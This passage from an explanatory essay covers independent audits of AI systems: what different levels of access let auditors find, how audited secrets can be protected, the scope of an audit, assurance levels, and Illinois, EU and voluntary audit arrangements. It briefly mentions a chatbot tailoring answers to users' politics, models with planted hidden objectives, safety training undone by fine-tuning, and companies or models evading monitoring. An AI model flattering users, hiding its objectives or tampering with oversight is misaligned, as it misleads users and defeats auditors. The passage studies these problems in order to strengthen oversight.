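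White-box access makes attacks stronger and faster. Several of the most effective attacks on closed language models began as white-box attacks on open ones. White-box access also lets an auditor disturb a model's internal activity directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger through the input. The auditor can also train the model further. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An auditor who only asks the model questions would not learn how easily those measures could be undone.

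Their example is a chatbot that may adjust its answers to please users with different politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for signs of this. An auditor with white-box access can train a small classifier to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier can't do this, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, although a poor classifier could miss information that the model uses.

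Outside-the-box access helps an auditor trace a fault to its source and decide where to look. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. The developer's own test results let an auditor focus on what the developer did not test.

The experiments with planted faults only partly support this case. Only the team limited to queries failed to find the hidden objective in Anthropic's model, but the best tools in *AuditBench* were black-box. More access gives auditors more methods to choose from, but they still have to find out which ones work.

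#### The security objection

Companies worry that auditors could leak a model or trade secrets, and a leaked model could also help criminals. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law in 2021, it argued that "there will always be better methods" of checking a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and describe safeguards that would allow deeper access:

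- **Technical:** The auditor sends an analysis to the company's servers, which run it on the real model and return the results without the parameters. The auditor can develop the analysis beforehand on a mock model with mock data.
- **Physical:** The auditor works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, inspects nuclear facilities on site.
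- **Legal:** Contracts and professional rules punish auditors who reveal secrets or use them for personal gain, as in finance.

The technical safeguard is weak because an auditor could reconstruct the model from enough requests. For example, if the auditor asks how much one connection in a neural network contributes and learns that a signal of 2 enters and 0.6 comes out, the parameter must be 0.3. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which the company can object to a particular request and someone else decides. They also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

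Brundage and colleagues add that a secure environment should stop the company from watching the tests, so it can't prepare for them next time. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count this against it, as financial auditors do.

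A combined tool suits these arrangements because it can run all three modules on the company's servers and release only the results. It can't make a company open its records. It also can't verify that the connected model is the one customers use, although cryptographic proofs can help for smaller models.

### Criteria and scope

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria for success instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. They also want auditors to write these down before seeing results, and to be free to widen an audit if they find something unexpected. A tool can store the criteria with a date so that nobody can quietly change them later. It can't determine whether a lender should tolerate a gap of 5 points or 10, and frontier models have no generally accepted set of detailed criteria.

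An audit's scope matters as much as its criteria, because a model can pass every test while the system around it fails. Davis and colleagues begin with the example of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had put updated control software into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors. Aviation has long had separate audits of how an aircraft's parts work together, but AI has few audits of this kind. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system.

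They distinguish three places where faults can arise, and a lender could have problems in all of them:

| Where the parts meet | Possible fault at the lender |
|---|---|
| Between components of one system | The application form sends a monthly income to a model that expects a yearly one |
| Between the system and its surroundings | Staff ask applicants in one group for more documents |
| Between two AI systems | A language model misreads a bank statement and gives the loan model the wrong income |

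The fault with the documents could double the lender's equal opportunity gap. Suppose the model approves 378 of the 420 creditworthy people in group A and 160 of the 200 in group B, as before, but 20 of those approved in A and 30 in B give up when staff ask for more paperwork. Then 85% of the creditworthy people in group A (358) and 65% of those in group B (130) receive a loan. The gap is 20 points instead of 10, although the model hasn't changed.

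Relying on another company's model adds further risks, including loss of access, which an accuracy test cannot predict. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, disrupting more than 60 accounts.

The audits reviewed by Davis and colleagues rarely measured how well a system's parts fitted together. About 10% checked whether components were compatible, and 7% checked whether anyone had clear authority over decisions. One study claimed to audit systems that detect skin cancer but measured only the models. Nearly 75% of the works used an internal approach, about a quarter involved outside suppliers, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal audit. They collected the works in late 2024, and about two-thirds proposed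 methods instead of applying existing ones, so practice may have improved since.

Brundage and colleagues describe similar mistakes at the level of a whole company. An auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the company's risks in several ways:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier model is in use inside the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions after the audit.
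- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, for example when an agent combines many steps that each look harmless.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not. A thief could use the stolen model without any of the product's safeguards.

A combined tool can test a lender's whole process, from application form to decision, and compare hashes to detect changed settings. It can only test systems that somebody has connected to it, so a person still has to ask what other systems the company is running.

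### Publication, oversight and follow-up

Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The company could correct factual errors in a draft and reply to the draft's conclusions, but the final record would include the company's objections. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what the company removes from the report to protect secrets.

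A tool can write a standard report and publish a hash of the full version, so anyone who later obtains that version can check whether it has been altered. But only a contract or a law can give the auditor the right to publish.

Someone also has to inspect the auditors. After Enron and other accounting scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation for bad work. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. Technical tests are easy to repeat from a good log, but software can't repeat a judgement about whether managers take safety seriously.

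The oversight body could itself be influenced by AI companies, auditors or a single government. Brundage and colleagues suggest varied funding and a board with many members from outside both industries, whom several governments would help appoint.

After the audit, a tool can keep each failed criterion open, remind its owner of the deadline and rerun the test, but it can't force a company to pay for a repair. Brundage and colleagues propose applying pressure by making a certificate valid only under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and safety settings. If these changed significantly, the certificate would drop to a lower status until an auditor reviewed the change.

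### Four levels of assurance

The word "audited" can describe anything from a few weeks of queries to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks, mainly queries to several versions of one system | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
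| 2, moderate | Months, with output probabilities, internal documents and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release gate for this product | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties |
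| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company has kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | New methods of evasion, hardware compromised before delivery |

In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable. They counted among the first audits at that level a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Even with heavy investment, they did not expect level 3 before early 2027 or level 4 before late 2027. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

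Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

At level 1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them, and some professions wouldn't call the result an audit. At level 2, they check a sample of the evidence directly, but a sample can miss a rare problem. Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year and ignored its own gate in 4 of them. An auditor who examined 20 decisions at random would have a 65% chance of missing all 4.

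Automated tests have a role at every level. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, so that different auditors apply them consistently and others can repeat them. They also match the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year and a model at each release, while software monitors continuously for changes in behaviour. A combined tool is well suited to the frequent checks but less so to finding new kinds of failure, for which Brundage and colleagues still consider loosely structured testing by people essential.

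A lender with a combined tool could reach part of level 2 with little work, because the auditor could rerun a sample of the logged tests and compare the verdicts with the release decisions. A person would still need to conduct the interviews and search for models missing from the log.

### Laws and agreements in late 2026

#### Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the audit requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must register with the state from January 2027, publish a safety framework from January 2028, and pay for an independent audit every year from then. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to comply.

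The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require the auditor to measure fairness or everyday accuracy, and it wouldn't cover the lender.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit provisions don't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

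The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are much like the physical safeguards that Casper and colleagues propose. The audit provisions do not appoint anyone to settle disputes over what is necessary.

The developer also strongly influences the criteria. The auditor checks compliance with the law, which requires each company to write its own safety framework and follow it. A company that sets a high threshold for calling a model dangerous could therefore pass an audit that a more cautious company would fail. However, the auditor must also assess internal controls, such as whether senior staff have real responsibility for safety, which leaves more room for independent judgement.

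Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect such things as trade secrets or security, and must explain them as far as it safely can. The bill gives state officials access to a redacted copy too, whereas Brundage and colleagues would sometimes show regulators everything.

The report must recommend improvements where the company has departed from the law in an important way, but the audit provisions don't require the company to adopt them. The state can fine a company that violates the law, including by skipping the audit, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first fine would be at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, and probably no more than the cost of a level 2 audit. A company's main reason to comply may therefore be its reputation.

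The duty could also change before the first audit. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. Under the Senate's version, a company could comply with equivalent federal rules instead, but only if those rules also required independent audits at least as strict.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering what a combined tool tests. High-risk systems under the Act, including those that score people's creditworthiness, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their providers must guard against adversarial examples. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, so a lender would have to choose its own.

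The law firm Cooley compares the Act's conformity assessments with Illinois's audits. This comparison overstates the independence of the Act's assessments, because for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider may carry out the assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. A lender could use a combined tool to produce much of the technical evidence, but its self-assessment would not be an independent audit. Cooley says Vietnam's AI law does require independent testing of high-risk systems, both before release and after significant changes.

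The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that they start at the latest in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

#### Voluntary agreements

The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

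Two of the six companies had already given outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Arrangement | Scope or access | Control over publication |
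|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Compliance with the law, including the company's own framework | The company publishes the report and makes the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | A scope agreed with OpenAI | The assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

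In all three arrangements, the company decides which outsiders to let in, but Illinois requires the audit and forbids tying the auditor's pay to the results. The voluntary agreements began sooner and give assessors more say over publication, but no law obliges the companies to continue them. If an assessor publishes something embarrassing, the company may not renew the assessor's access.

METR's access at Anthropic could support conclusions at level 2 or higher, depending on what its staff are allowed to examine. OpenAI's agreed scopes fall short of level 3, where an auditor can look into any area of concern.

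### Objections and replies

#### Audits can make weak practice look respectable

A buyer who reads that auditors "found no evidence" of danger may not realise that the auditors spent three weeks on one product. Companies may also learn to satisfy the auditor's checklist without becoming any safer. Brundage and colleagues warn against audits that become a "checkbox exercise". They propose that every report state its assurance level, scope and exclusions, and that an oversight body penalise poor audits. These disclosures should help careful readers, but a company's advertising could still leave them out.

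*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may treat minimum standards as a target. It proposes a certificate based on how a system affects people after release, so that companies benefit from exceeding the minimum. In a survey it cites of 56 people in venture capital, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. A trustworthy certificate could help such investors. However, the paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which promotes certification, and a certificate would raise the same problems about who pays and who sets the criteria.

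#### The standards are immature

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but existing standards come mostly from other fields. The 58 works that Davis and colleagues reviewed measured 33 different qualities, so two auditors could examine the same system and measure almost entirely different things. Standards could also go out of date quickly, because setting them usually takes years and AI models change within months.

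Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. For example, the lender's auditor might always have to test whether small changes to an application can overturn a correct decision, but would use the strongest attack known at the time. Without imperfect audits, there would often be no outside check. Illinois has until 2028 to benefit from the pilots, and Levi and colleagues, who work for the law firm Skadden, suggest that companies run a trial audit before then.

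#### There are too few auditors

METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If a few organisations audit every frontier company, a mistake in their methods could affect the whole industry, and a company that falls out with one would have few others to turn to. Brundage and colleagues hope to find more auditors in universities and to combine large professional firms with small specialist ones. They want any legal requirements to take account of realistic estimates of how many auditors will be available. They argue that demand for audits can help increase that number, but that requiring more audits than auditors can properly do encourages people to cut corners. Automated tests would leave scarce experts more time for work that needs judgement.

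Many of the people making these replies have an interest in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI companies. Cooley and Skadden sell legal advice to companies that face audits. Their factual accounts of the Illinois law are useful, but the firms benefit if companies think preparing for it is complicated.

#### Honest reports can hurt the company

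Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. A company that followed this advice might keep part of the material behind an audit secret. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a similar problem with voluntary disclosure, where a company that documents a weakness takes a legal risk that a competitor avoids by staying silent. Compulsory audits reduce this disadvantage because the competitor has to publish a report too.
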